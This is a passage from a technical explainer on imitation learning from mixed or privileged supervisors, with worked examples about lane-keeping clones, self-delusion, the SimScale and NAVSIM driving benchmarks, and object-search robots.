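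They also pooled data for four simulated robots that walk, run or hop, each with one expert demonstration and a larger supplementary set. When the supplementary set came from the training history of a policy that soon reached expert level, the pooled clones did better on average than clones of the expert demonstration alone. When it included the expert's states with noise added to the actions, the pooled clones did worse. These experiments mixed sources, but all the data came from learned policies, not from people or hand-written controllers.

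### The edge of the lane

The overall success rate hides how unevenly the two drivers influence the clone. Suppose that at a given moment the car is at the edge of the lane in one of every 1,000 human drives and in one of every 20 program drives. The frequencies are 0.001 and 0.05. With equal shares, the probability that the clone copies the program there is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.05}{0.5\times0.05+0.5\times0.001}\approx 0.98$$

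At the edge of the lane, the clone mostly copies the program, because the program drives worse and so ends up there more often. If the engineer counts every human record ten times in the training loss, the human's effective frequency at the edge rises to 0.01, but the clone still copies the program 83% of the time. In the middle of the lane, where both drivers are equally common, the same weighting reduces how often the clone copies the program from 50% to 9%.

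| Weight on each human record | Copies program in mid-lane | Copies program at the edge | Overall success of an exact clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 98% | 0.775 |
| 10 | 9% | 83% | 0.918 |
| 100 | 1% | 33% | 0.947 |

The program still has a clear influence on the clone at the edge, where a drifting car is in the most danger. An engineer who looked only at the success rate would miss this and conclude that the tenfold weight had almost removed the program from the clone.

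If the person was never at the edge, the human term in the formula is zero, so the clone always copies the program there, whatever nonzero weight the program's records get. This can happen with a finite dataset even if the person does occasionally reach the edge. Out of 100 human drives, there is about a 90% chance that none is at the edge at the moment in question. Methods that compute separate weights for individual episodes or actions can discard the program's records from the edge, but they cannot supply unrecorded human actions.

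If neither driver ever visited a state, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and Li and colleagues' clone chooses among all actions with equal probability. A neural network instead extrapolates from states it treats as similar, and the data doesn't directly constrain the result.

An exact clone would reach the edge only as often as the pool does, and its success rate would remain the weighted average. Real clones make their own steering errors, as the cases of compounding error showed, so they can reach the edge more often than either driver. The program's behaviour at the edge therefore matters more than its share of the drives would suggest.

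Suppose a clone trained on the person alone slips to the edge on 20% of its drives and recovers half the time, so 10% of its drives fail there. Adding the program's records from the edge changes how the clone steers there but not how it drives elsewhere. If the program's steering brings the car back nine times out of ten, these failures fall to 2% of drives. If it works only one time in ten, they rise to 18%. A program with a low overall success rate could have either effect. It might fail because it brakes too late for sharp bends but still be excellent at returning to the lane, or it might fail because it oversteers at the edge.

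Li and colleagues' theory is only partly consistent with this. They class a poor action as harmful in a state the expert visits, and as neither clearly helpful nor clearly harmful anywhere else. They also prove that if the weaker supervisor never enters the expert's states, the guarantee is as good as for cloning the expert alone. This condition is extreme, since two drivers who start in the same place share at least that state. The guarantee also assumes the worst possible outcome after the clone first departs from the expert, so it would be the same whether the weaker supervisor's actions steered the car back on course or off the road.

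### Averaging a left swerve and a right swerve

The person passes the parked car on the left, and the program passes it on the right. Even if the parked car blocks the middle of the lane, an exact clone with access to the full state cannot hit it more often than its supervisors did. Once the clone's car has pulled well to the left, its position and heading appear only in the person's records, so the clone keeps copying the person.

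Squared error, which Liu, in *1. Imitation Learning*, pairs with policies that give a single action, leads to a different result. Suppose that on approaching the parked car the person steers 10 degrees left and the program 10 degrees right, and let p be the fraction of records from that state that come from the person. If u is the clone's steering angle, with right counted as positive, its expected squared error is

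$$p\,(u+10)^2+(1-p)\,(u-10)^2$$

The minimum is at u = 10 − 20p, the average of the recorded angles. When p is one half, the clone steers straight ahead into the parked car. Its squared error is 100, compared with 200 for always going left or always going right, so training selects the angle that causes the collision. With 70% of the records from the person, the clone steers four degrees left, which may still not be enough to miss the car.

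The average-return result fails here because the clone takes an action that neither driver took. A clone of two good drivers can therefore crash every time. Averaging does little harm when the actions between the two recorded ones are also safe. If the person steers two degrees into a gentle bend and the program steers four, three degrees is probably fine.

The logarithmic loss alone does not prevent the collision. If the policy's output is a single bell curve, the best fit to an even split is centred straight ahead with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. About 38% of the sampled angles would lie within five degrees of straight ahead, where neither driver steered. The policy needs an output that can represent two separate choices, such as a separate probability for each of many steering angles. The problem can also arise with a single supervisor who sometimes goes left and sometimes right,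 but pooling makes it more likely because different supervisors may have different habits.

### A clone that remembers its own driving

A clone that also receives the history of the drive can infer which driver it has been following. When the person and the program face the same road, the probability that a drive belongs to supervisor i is

$$P(i\mid\text{history})\;\propto\;w_i\prod_{\tau}\pi_i(a_\tau\mid s_\tau)$$

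where τ runs over the steps so far. The product is large for a supervisor who would often have taken those actions.

Suppose the two drivers are equally probable at first, and a small drift towards the verge occurs in 10% of the program's drives and 1% of the person's. The drift is ten times as likely under the program, so it raises the probability that the program is driving to 10/11, or about 0.91. After the drift, a clone trained on such histories steers like the program 91% of the time. A second drift with the same likelihood ratio would raise the figure to 99%.

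This inference does no harm if the model is exact. Out of 1,000 drives by such a clone, 55 would contain the drift, of which 50 would continue like the program and five like the person, the same split as in the recorded drives. Half of all the clone's drives would be like the person's throughout and half like the program's, as in the recordings. Memory therefore makes each drive more consistent but leaves the overall success rate at 0.775.

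The inference is harmful when the clone's own error causes the drift. Suppose inaccurate steering adds the same drift to another 50 drives in every 1,000. These drifts carry no information about which driver the clone was copying, but they look the same in its history, so the probability that it copies the program for the rest of the drive still rises from 50% to 91%. If the two styles keep their usual success rates from that point on, those drives succeed about 14 percentage points less often. Driving like the program also causes more drifts, and each one makes the clone more likely to keep copying the program.

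Experiments with chess suggest that networks learn to infer a player's skill from a record of play. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a network to predict the next character in transcripts of 16 million games between people. The transcripts contained moves but no player ratings. A simple classifier using the network's internal activity could still distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% when it used the activity of a network with random weights.

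Karvonen then had the network play against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish. The network won 69.6% of games from the normal starting position, but only 16.7% when each game began with 20 random moves. Karvonen subtracted the network's average activity in games by weak players from its average activity in games by strong ones, and added the difference to the network's activity as it played. This raised its win rate to 43.2% after random openings, but only to 72.3% from the normal start.

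Karvonen suggests that the network predicted weak moves after a random opening because the earlier moves looked like those of weak players. The large gain from the added signal supports this, since it shows the network could play those positions considerably better than it did. This explanation does not account for the whole fall in win rate, which remained well below its usual level even with the signal. Random positions may also be unfamiliar to the network. The bad opening moves also came from the experimenter rather than from the network's own errors.

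*Playing Dumb* (2026) examined Maia-2, a chess network that receives a player's rating and predicts the moves of somebody at that level. The experiments did not support the idea that Maia-2 lost its knowledge of the measured chess concepts when it imitated weaker players. A clone can therefore play poorly because it is accurately imitating a weak supervisor, even if it is able to play better.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how errors in a language model's record of its own actions affect its later accuracy. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as the words arrived one at a time. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen proportion of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were on the hundredth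 turn. Larger models coped better with long, error-free histories, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

This resembles the car that drifts once and then drives like the program, although Sinha and colleagues did not test whether the models were inferring a less competent author. They attribute the effect to training that rewards the most likely continuation of a text. Versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the earlier history also reduced the problem in models that did not reason first. For the car, however, this would also remove the information that keeps a drive consistent.

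### When a clone treats its choices as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses a more general form of this mistake, called *self-delusion*. A clone chooses an action without knowing a fact its supervisor knew, then treats its own action as evidence about that fact.

Their simplest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A clone that does not know where the prize is opens each box half the time, as it should if it has to guess. But in every recorded game, the box the expert chose contained the prize, so once the clone has picked a box, it predicts the prize with certainty, even though the true probability is still one half.

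In a longer example, the clone plays five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the clone tries a machine at random and loses. The loss should divide the odds that this machine is the best, compared with any one of the others, by three. But the clone also multiplies those odds by six, because an expert would be six times as likely to choose the best machine as any other given machine. The odds therefore double after a loss, and the probability the clone assigns to this machine being the best rises from 20% to 33%.

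Ortega and colleagues show three simulated runs of 20 rounds with this reasoning. In two of them, the clone settled on a wrong machine. They compare these with three runs in which the clone ignored its own choices as evidence and learned only from the payouts, and in each of those it came to favour the best machine. In causal terms, this treats an action as an *intervention*, something the clone did without knowing the hidden fact. For a hidden fact θ, actions a and observations o, the probabilities are

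$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\prod_t P(o_t\mid\theta,a_t)$$

where do(a) marks the actions as interventions. For the losing machine, the probability would fall from 20% to about 8%.

While the clone is driving, there is no true answer to whether the person or the program is at the wheel. If the clone acts on the assumption that it is imitating the program, the rest of the drive becomes an imitation of the program, and the road behaves as it always does. The box example is different because acting as though the prize were in the left box does not put it there. Since either assumption about the driver can be carried through in this way, an exact model of the pooled drives merely reproduces the mixture of human and program driving.

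*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan et al., 2022) gives the example of human drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down when there may be ice, even if they cannot see any. The clone, which does not have the forecast, may drive fast and then infer from its own speed that there is no ice.

Suppose that one day in five is icy, and that drivers who know the forecast go fast on 5% of icy days and 95% of dry ones. They drive fast on 77% of all days, and drive fast on ice on 1% of all days. A clone that copies their overall frequency without knowing the forecast drives fast on ice on 0.77 × 0.20, or about 15%, of days. If it then treats its own speed as evidence about ice, it puts the probability of ice at 1.3%, when the true figure is 20%. Ample data and an exact fit would not correct this error, because the recorded drivers' speed really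 was evidence about the ice.

Treating its speed as an intervention would keep the clone's estimate at 20% until it had evidence from the road. The clone still wouldn't be cautious, because it would choose its speed by averaging what informed drivers do on icy and dry days. The Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* makes a related argument about language models. A person who knows a fact seldom asks about it, so a clone that lacks the fact will also seldom ask, and will instead guess and act as if it knew. Similarly, a driver who has heard the forecast has less reason to test the brakes, and a clone of that driver would test them just as rarely.

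DAgger's labels can correct this if the person who supplies them knows the hidden fact. The data then includes fast driving on icy days with the label "slow down", so the clone's own speed stops being a sign of a dry road. Ortega and colleagues note that DAgger was originally a remedy for distribution shift. Its advantage over ordinary cloning shrinks as the clone learns to predict the expert's actions exactly, but the bias from hidden facts remains no matter how expressive the model or how large the dataset. Human labels collected after the clone drifts would similarly weaken the link between a drift and the program's style.

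Ortega and colleagues argue that recorded demonstrations alone are not enough in general, because they do not show what the expert would have done after an action the clone chose without knowing the hidden fact. Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings can be enough under strong assumptions: the hidden fact stays fixed within each demonstration, there are infinitely many demonstrations, each infinitely long, and every action recurs in every state.

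The size of the mistake depends on where the evidence comes from. Vuorio and colleagues expect a small delusion when the world's response quickly reveals the hidden fact, as when the car skids at the first touch of the brakes. They expect a large one when the supervisor's actions reveal much more than the world does. If the only ice is on a bridge near the end of the route, for example, informed drivers may go slowly all the way. A clone that sets off fast gets no evidence of its mistake until it reaches the bridge.

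## Driving: human logs combined with a rule-based planner

The closest real counterpart to the person and the steering program comes from self-driving research. In *SIMSCALE*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) trained camera-based driving policies on about 100,000 recorded human scenarios and up to 237,000 simulated ones. The simulated scenarios put the car where the human driver had not been, and in the main version a hand-engineered planner supplied the actions. The training data therefore mixed the two supervisors, although they mostly covered different states. An action in these studies is a path for the next four seconds, not a single steering angle.

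### PDM-Closed

The planner was PDM-Closed, which Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues introduced in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). It builds on the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula more than twenty years old for following the car ahead:

$$\text{acceleration}=a-a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta}-a\,(s^*/s)^2$$

Here v is the car's speed, v<sub>0</sub> its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* a safety margin. An engineer chooses the maximum acceleration a and the exponent δ. With δ = 4, a car travelling at half its target speed, with a gap of twice the safety margin, accelerates at 69% of the maximum. If the gap shrinks to the safety margin, the car brakes gently.

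PDM-Closed uses this formula to generate options and then picks one:

1. It searches the map for lanes that follow the route and takes their centreline.
2. It runs the formula at five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit. For each speed it tries the centreline and a line one metre to either side, which makes 15 candidate paths.
3. It assumes that everybody else on the road will keep their current velocity, and simulates each candidate for four seconds.
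4. It scores the candidates for obeying traffic rules, making progress and comfort, and follows the best one. If even that one would collide within two seconds, it brakes hard.

The planner needs a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users, which the camera-based clones do not receive.

Whether PDM-Closed is a weaker supervisor than the human depends on the test. Dauner and colleagues ran it in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. In traffic that reacts to the car, PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 and the best purely learned planner they tested scored 72. A replay of the human's recorded path scored 80, partly because a recording cannot react to anything. When the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, the human replay scored 94 and PDM-Closed 93. On the ordinary scenes of NAVSIM, a later benchmark that uses the same recordings, *DriveZero*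 (2026) lists 94.8 for the human and 89.1 for PDM-Closed.

### Putting the car where no human drove

Tian and colleagues reconstructed the recorded scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, which turns photographs into a cloud of coloured blobs that a computer can draw from new viewpoints. They then simulated two four-second stretches for each new scenario.

In the first stretch, the car follows a path that differs from the human driver's, taken from a list of 16,384 typical human paths. The path ends within 2 metres sideways and 20 metres lengthwise of the human's endpoint, with the car's heading within 20 degrees of the human's. The researchers dropped paths that crashed or left the road. Surrounding vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, so they respond to the car's new position.

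In the second stretch, a pseudo-expert continues driving from the displaced position, and its path becomes the training label. Tian and colleagues compared two pseudo-experts. The *recovery* version searches about 103,000 recorded human paths for one that starts at a similar speed and would bring the car back to where the original driver was by then. A program therefore chooses the path, but a person drove it in another scene. The *planner* version runs PDM-Closed.

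A strict filter then removed every path that broke a rule or made too little progress, so the clones were never trained on the planner's bad drives, and the driving they imitated was better than PDM-Closed's own. The filter left 147,000 recovery scenes and 237,000 planner scenes. The planner scenes made up about 70% of the pool once they were added to the human data.

Tian and colleagues trained three types of policy. LTF is a regression policy, which outputs one path and is penalized for its distance from the label. DiffusionDrive starts from noisy paths and cleans them up step by step, so it can represent several good paths. GTRS-Dense scores thousands of fixed paths and picks the one with the highest score. They trained GTRS-Dense with two image networks, ResNet34 and the larger V2-99.

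### What the benchmarks measure

Both of SimScale's tests use the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), which runs from 0 to 100. The score is a weighted average of progress, distance from danger, lane keeping and comfort, multiplied by penalties for collisions that are the car's fault, leaving the road, driving the wrong way and running red lights. Hitting another vehicle reduces the score for that scene to zero.

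The test, navtest, has 12,146 real scenes, and in each the policy plans once from recorded images. Tian and colleagues call it closed-loop, but the policy never has to respond to the consequences of its plan. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that this one-plan format is best viewed as open-loop evaluation.

The harder test, navhard, adds a second stage. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, rendered images in advance from positions around the human's endpoint, and the policy has to plan again from each of them. A second-stage position x<sub>i</sub> counts for more if it is close to x̂, the endpoint of the policy's first plan:

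$$w_i\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-\hat x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \sigma^2=0.1\text{ m}^2$$

A position half a metre from the endpoint gets 29% of the weight of one exactly on it, and a position a metre away gets less than 1%. The evaluator multiplies the scores from the two stages, so a policy that scores 70 and then 50 gets 35. *CodeWAM* (2026) explains that the evaluator does this for each scene before averaging, so the total can differ slightly from the product of the two average scores.

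### Planner labels and recovery labels

Every policy improved on navhard when Tian and colleagues added simulated scenes to the human ones:

| Policy | Human data only | With recovery labels | With planner labels | With rule scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 24.4 | 29.8 | 30.2 | – |
| DiffusionDrive | 27.5 | 30.4 | 32.6 | – |
| GTRS-Dense, smaller | 38.3 | 43.0 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| GTRS-Dense, larger | 41.9 | 46.4 | 47.7 | 48.0 |

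The gains on navtest were smaller. With planner labels, LTF rose from 81.5 to 84.4 and DiffusionDrive from 84.2 to 85.9. Adding enough planner-labelled data to make up most of the training set therefore improved driving even on ordinary scenes, where the human outscores the planner. If the human and planner labels had covered the same states, a policy that cloned the mix exactly would have scored lower than one that cloned the human alone.

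Planner labels beat recovery labels for all four policies on navhard. The planner sets were larger, but size probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because the benefit of recovery labels also levelled off sooner as the researchers added scenes. Recovery paths always lead back to the same human drive, so extra scenes add little variety. Recovery labels did better only when there was little simulated data. Tian and colleagues suggest that these labels are easier to learn because they resemble the human data.

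The type of policy also mattered. With planner labels, LTF stopped improving and began to decline once there was as much simulated data as real data, while DiffusionDrive, a network of similar size, kept improving almost linearly. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the averaging of incompatible actions, since a larger dataset contains more varied responses to similar-looking scenes and LTF can output only one path. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and the two policies differ in other ways.

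The clones also seem to have picked up one of PDM-Closed's faults. PDM-Closed does badly on extended comfort, the part of the score that measures whether successive plans agree, with 36.0 in the first stage of navhard and 25.4 in the second. DiffusionDrive's second-stage extended comfort fell from 72.8 to 46.8 with recovery labels and to 31.9 with planner labels, but hardly changed on navtest. This is roughly what the mixture formula predicts, since a clone should copy the program most closely in states that only the program has visited. The fit isn't perfect, because planner labels also lowered DiffusionDrive's extended comfort by 20 points in the first stage, which uses real scenes that humans drove.

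### Rules that score instead of steer

The rules a planner uses to label each state with one action can also rate every path the policy might choose, without picking one for it to copy. The last column of the table comes from this second use.

Li, Wang and colleagues used this approach in *Hydra-MDP* (2024), which won the 2024 NAVSIM challenge. They grouped 700,000 human paths from the nuPlan recordings into as many as 8,192 typical ones. They then simulated each typical path in every training scene and recorded outcomes such as whether it would crash or leave the road. This took some 800 million simulations across about 100,000 scenes. The network learned to predict these outcomes from camera and laser-scanner data, and also learned which paths were close to the one the human took.

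Human and rules therefore train separate outputs, and the policy combines them only when it drives. It chooses the path T with the lowest cost:

$$-\bigl[w_1\log S_{\text{human}}+w_2\log S_{\text{no crash}}+w_3\log S_{\text{on road}}+w_4\log(5S_{\text{time to collision}}+2S_{\text{comfort}}+5S_{\text{progress}})\bigr]$$

Each S is the network's prediction for that path. The best weights were between 0.01 and 0.1 for human likeness and between 0.1 and 1 for avoiding crashes. With weights of 0.05 and 0.5, a path that scores 0.05 for human likeness and has a 95% predicted chance of avoiding a crash easily beats an otherwise equal path that scores 0.5 and has a 20% chance.

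Scoring the paths avoids the problem of the parked car. The paths to the left and right can both score well while the path straight ahead scores badly, and the policy doesn't average them. The policy can also choose a path that PDM-Closed would never have proposed, because that planner considers only 15. But an engineer has to set the list of paths in advance, and any mistake in the rules affects the score of every path.

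Imitation alone reached 80.9 on navtest under an earlier version of the score with fewer rules. Adding the rule predictions raised this to 83.0, tuning the weights raised it to 85.7, and predicting progress as well raised it to 86.5. When the network learned only the total score instead of the separate rules, it reached 80.2, slightly worse than imitation alone.

*Hydra-MDP++* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) dropped the laser scanner and added rules for traffic lights, lane keeping and consistency between successive plans. With the larger image network, its policy scored 91.0 on the older measure, compared with 89.1 for PDM-Closed. A student can therefore outscore the planner whose rules it learned from, even without the planner's exact knowledge of the scene. The margin may overstate the student's advantage, because NAVSIM's version of PDM-Closed has a braking limitation that may cause extra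 collisions.

GTRS-Dense works in a similar way. In SimScale's reward-only variant, it still imitates humans in real scenes, but in simulated scenes it learns only the rule scores and has no path to copy. This variant did slightly better than planner labels for both network sizes, although the paper's tables disagree on the smaller network's score. One table gives 45.9, just below planner labels, while three others give 46.9. The headline gain of 8.6 points over the baseline of 38.3 matches the higher figure, so 45.9 is probably a misprint. Either way, the difference from planner labels is less than a point.

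The human paths were still useful. When Tian and colleagues trained GTRS-Dense on only the rule scores of real scenes, without human paths to imitate, the smaller version's score fell from 38.3 to 37.6 and the larger version's from 41.9 to 38.8.

Tian and colleagues also averaged the predicted scores of three larger GTRS-Dense networks, one trained on recovery labels, one on planner labels and one on rule scores only. The combination reached 50.9, nearly three points more than the best of the three alone. They attribute the gain to the supervisors' different strengths. But averaging several networks often helps anyway, and they don't compare this result with an average of three networks trained on the same labels.

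### New states or new labels?

SimScale changed both the states in the data and the source of the labels. Several comparisons suggest that most of the improvement came from the new states.

Recovery labels come from human paths, so they add new states without adding the planner's way of driving. LTF gained 5.4 points with recovery labels and 5.8 with planner labels. The gains were 2.9 versus 5.1 for DiffusionDrive, and 4.7 versus 7.8 and 4.5 versus 5.8 for the two versions of GTRS-Dense. PDM-Closed's driving accounts for at most the difference between the two gains, and some of that difference may come from the 90,000 extra scenes with planner labels.

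The reward-only variant is a cleaner test because it changes only the states and keeps the type of supervision the same. GTRS-Dense already learned rule scores for real scenes without simulation. Adding simulated scenes with the same kind of scores, and no new paths to copy, improved the smaller version by 8.6 points. Tian and colleagues did not run the reverse experiment, which would give PDM-Closed's labels to the human's own states.

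The gains also stayed about as large when the researchers varied the number of human scenarios from 10,000 to 100,000, with simulated data in proportion. This makes sense if even a large amount of ordinary driving rarely includes a car that is two metres out of place.

Which states an engineer adds may matter more than how many. *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training* (2026) compared SimScale's data with a smaller, tuned mixture on navtest, using the older score. A regression policy reached 84.8 with real data, 86.4 with the full recovery set and 87.3 with all 237,000 planner scenes. It reached 87.2 with the tuned mixture, which had only 50,000 synthetic scenes.

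The size of the gain on navhard is harder to trust because SimScale's training states closely resemble those in the test's second stage, though they come from different scenes. Cao and colleagues placed their test positions every half metre up to two metres to each side and every five metres along the road, with headings within 20 degrees of the human's. SimScale used the same spacing, sideways range and heading limit, and both projects built their images with versions of the same reconstruction software.

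With recovery labels, LTF's improvement came entirely from the second stage. Its score in the first stage, which uses real images, fell slightly from 61.3 to 60.7. With planner labels, its first-stage score rose to 66.3, and all the policies improved on navtest, which has no rendered images. So the benefit extends to real images, but it is probably smaller there than on navhard.

Familiarity with rendered images probably explains less of the gain than familiarity with displaced positions. Cao and colleagues tested an LTF trained only on real images, and it scored 62.3 on real first-stage scenes. It scored 61.0 on rendered copies of those scenes, about one point lower, and 44.2 on rendered scenes with the car displaced, a further drop of nearly 17 points.

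### Does the score favour the planner?

The NAVSIM benchmark shares much of its design with PDM-Closed. According to *Mosaic* (2026), the planner's designers built it to maximise its nuPlan score, and Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that its internal scoring closely resembles nuPlan's. *NAVSIM* (2024) then adopted the planner's scoring function and named the benchmark score after it. The benchmark measures progress as a fraction of the progress PDM-Closed would make, so PDM-Closed gets 100 for progress in both stages of navhard.

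SimScale used the extended score again to choose its displaced states, filter its labels and train GTRS-Dense. A policy that learns from these rules therefore has an advantage over one that only copies people. Li, Li and colleagues measured one part of this advantage by training Hydra-MDP++ with and without the newer rules in the extended score. Adding the newer rules raised the score from 79.5 to 80.6 for the smaller network and from 83.4 to 84.1 for the larger one, but the larger network became slightly worse at staying on the road and making progress.

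Traffic is another possible source of bias. The other vehicles in navhard follow the Intelligent Driver Model, on which PDM-Closed is based. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the nuPlan benchmark, warns that this kind of overlap may give planners an unfair advantage. SimScale's simulated traffic follows the same model, and policies trained on its reactive scenes did better than those trained on a larger number of scenes in which the traffic replayed its recorded movements. Some of that improvement could come from training with the same traffic model that the test uses.

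The score is still meaningful, because it penalizes crashes and leaving the road, and the human beats PDM-Closed on navtest even under the planner's own rules. Cao and colleagues also compared scores from their two-stage test with scores from full nuPlan simulations for 83 planners, and one predicted 80% of the variation in the other. But nuPlan's score uses similar rules, and 15 of the planners were variants of PDM-Closed. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their test predicts performance on real roads.

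SimScale's policies scored below PDM-Closed on navhard. The planner scored 51.3 in Tian and colleagues' tests, just above their best combination of networks. On the public leaderboard in March 2026, after the benchmark had changed, it scored 56.6 and SimScale's entry scored 53.2. By September 2026, *DriveZero* had reported a camera-based policy that beat the planner. This policy used SimScale's simulated data but replaced the human demonstrations with a teacher trained by reinforcement learning. With the added data, it also outperformed the other policies compared in HUGSIM, a simulator in which the car's earlier actions affect the situations it faces later. This is some evidence that the simulated scenes help outside NAVSIM, although not for a mixture that includes human drivers.

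### Changing who explores

Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025) used a more direct measure in *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They let policies drive continuously in a simulator, counted collisions, and measured the share of the route completed.

The method uses different policies to reach states and to label them. Learned policies with added noise, or a policy that picks paths at random, first drive in the simulator and sometimes crash. A pseudo-expert then labels each state with a better path, made by blending the two nearest pieces of the human's recorded route. The final policy learns partly by copying these paths and partly by *offline reinforcement learning*, which uses a fixed set of recorded drives to estimate which actions lead to good results.

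Even without reinforcement learning, a policy trained on pseudo-expert labels collided in 38.2% of the safety-critical tests, compared with 65.9% for one cloned from human driving alone. In ordinary driving, it completed 31.8% of the average route, slightly less than the human-only policy's 34.1%. Adding reinforcement learning raised route completion to 52.8% and cut safety-critical collisions to 29.9%. When Noguchi and Yamamoto instead trained the policy to copy the noisy drivers themselves, it became so cautious that it completed only 16.0% of the route.

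They then kept the number of recorded drives fixed and varied who had driven. The results were far from an average of the ingredients:

| Who collected the data | Route completed | Safety-critical collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with moderate noise | 40.7% | 45.0% |
| Same policy with twice the noise | 70.9% | 69.4% |
| Equal mix of the two | 46.5% | 28.1% |
| The two, plus one random drive in twelve | 46.7% | 56.5% |
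| Moderate noise and random, equal mix | 72.0% | 74.7% |

The equal mix of the two noise levels led to fewer collisions than either level alone. This doesn't contradict the averaging result for exact clones, because these drivers' drives determined which states and accidents the final policy could learn from, and the policy didn't copy the drivers themselves.

When Noguchi and Yamamoto replaced only about a twelfth of the drives with random ones (fourth row of the table), collisions doubled with no gain in distance. Random drives probably made up an even smaller share of the frames, because they tended to end early, averaging 7.6 frames compared with 11.3 for the policy with moderate noise.

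Noguchi and Yamamoto suspect that random data makes driving straight look better than it is. On an empty road, driving straight is much better than swerving for no reason, so the policy may learn to value it too highly when it ought to stop. They did not test this directly, and the exact ranking of mixtures is uncertain because there were only 20 safety-critical scenes. For example, collisions rose from 28.1% to 51.2% when they added a third, less noisy version of the policy to the best mix, and randomness in the data does not easily explain that increase.

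## Programs that know more than the clone: object search, simulated driving and NetHack

PDM-Closed's detailed map is an example of *privileged information*, meaning facts that a supervisor has and its clone lacks. Hand-engineered controllers often depend on it, because a program is much easier to write if it can read the facts it needs from the simulator. But the clone may be unable to reproduce the program's actions from what it observes.

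### The imitation gap

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, named this problem the *imitation gap*. One of their examples is a game with several doors. The first door needs a code, which is the same in every game, and opening it earns 1 point. Of the doors that need no code, one earns 2 points and the rest lose 2, and which one is good changes from game to game. A program that knows the good door opens it immediately. The clone cannot tell the uncoded doors apart, so it copies the program by opening one of them at random. With four doors in total, it loses two thirds of a point on average. It could have earned 1 point by learning the code, but the program never demonstrated it.

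Weihs and colleagues prove that a clone with enough capacity averages the program's choices over all the states that look the same to it. If the clone observes o, and P(s|o) is the probability that the true state is s, the best fit to the program's policy π* is

$$\hat\pi(a\mid o)=\sum_s P(s\mid o)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)$$

This has the same form as the formula for a pool of supervisors, except that the hidden variable is a state instead of a driver. The gap is a form of misspecification, and more data does not close it.

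Their second example is a corridor with a goal at one end. Suppose each end is ten steps away and the clone can see one step ahead. The program knows where the goal is and walks straight to it, so before an end comes into view, half of its labels are left and half are right. A clone that picks a direction at random at every step takes 81 steps on average to see an end. A searcher that picks one direction and keeps to it takes nine. Including the rest of the walk to the goal, which may be at the other end, the averages are 91 and 19 steps.

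In a two-dimensional version, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the program and the clone could see. Clones were nearly optimal when both saw equally far. They did much worse when the program saw even a little farther, although the largest differences in range did not always produce the worst clones.

Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, give a sufficient condition for having no gap, which is that the program's action, given the clone's observation, does not depend on anything else the program observes. A program can therefore use a full map without creating a gap, as long as it acts as it would have without one.

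### Searching a house for an object

In *object-goal navigation*, a virtual robot starts in an unfamiliar house with an instruction such as "find a bed". It has a camera and a position sensor but no map. In most of these studies, it succeeds if it stops within a metre of a bed in at most 500 steps.

Ramrakhya, Undersander and colleagues (2022), in *Habitat-Web*, paid people to steer the robot through a web browser and collected about 80,000 searches. They also wrote a program that used the map to follow the shortest path to the nearest target. The program took 67 steps on average and always succeeded. People took 243 steps on average and succeeded within the limit 88.9% of the time, but they looked into rooms, checked corners and saw about twice as much of the house as the program did. Clones of the program did not often succeed or learn to search, and *Habitat-Web* concludes that shortest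 paths cannot be imitated.

*PIRLNav* (Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues, 2023) added a third supervisor, a *frontier exploration* program that starts without a map. It builds one as it explores, covering as much ground as possible, and takes the shortest path to the target once it detects it. The researchers trained a separate clone on about 12 million steps of data from each supervisor, then tested the clones in houses that were not in the training data.

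| Supervisor | Demonstrations | Success of clone | Success after reinforcement learning, from equal starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 240,000 | 6.4% | 43.6% |
| Frontier exploration | 70,000 | 44.9% | 51.3% |
| People | 77,000 | 64.1% | 66.1% |

The last column comes from a control experiment. Ramrakhya and colleagues trained the clones further with reinforcement learning, rewarding them only for finding the object. A better clone would have had a head start, so they used versions of all three that succeeded about 48% of the time in training houses. The shortest-path clone never did better than this, so the other two versions came from earlier in their training. After reinforcement learning, the policy that began as a clone of people still did far better than the others in unseen houses, even though it had started slightly behind the frontier clone there.

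The shortest-path clone succeeded 48% of the time in training houses but only 6.4% of the time in new ones. The network probably learned to recognise the training houses and learned where the beds were in each, which gave it information that the program got from its map. That information is useless in a new house. After reinforcement learning, the policy still did well in training houses and poorly elsewhere.

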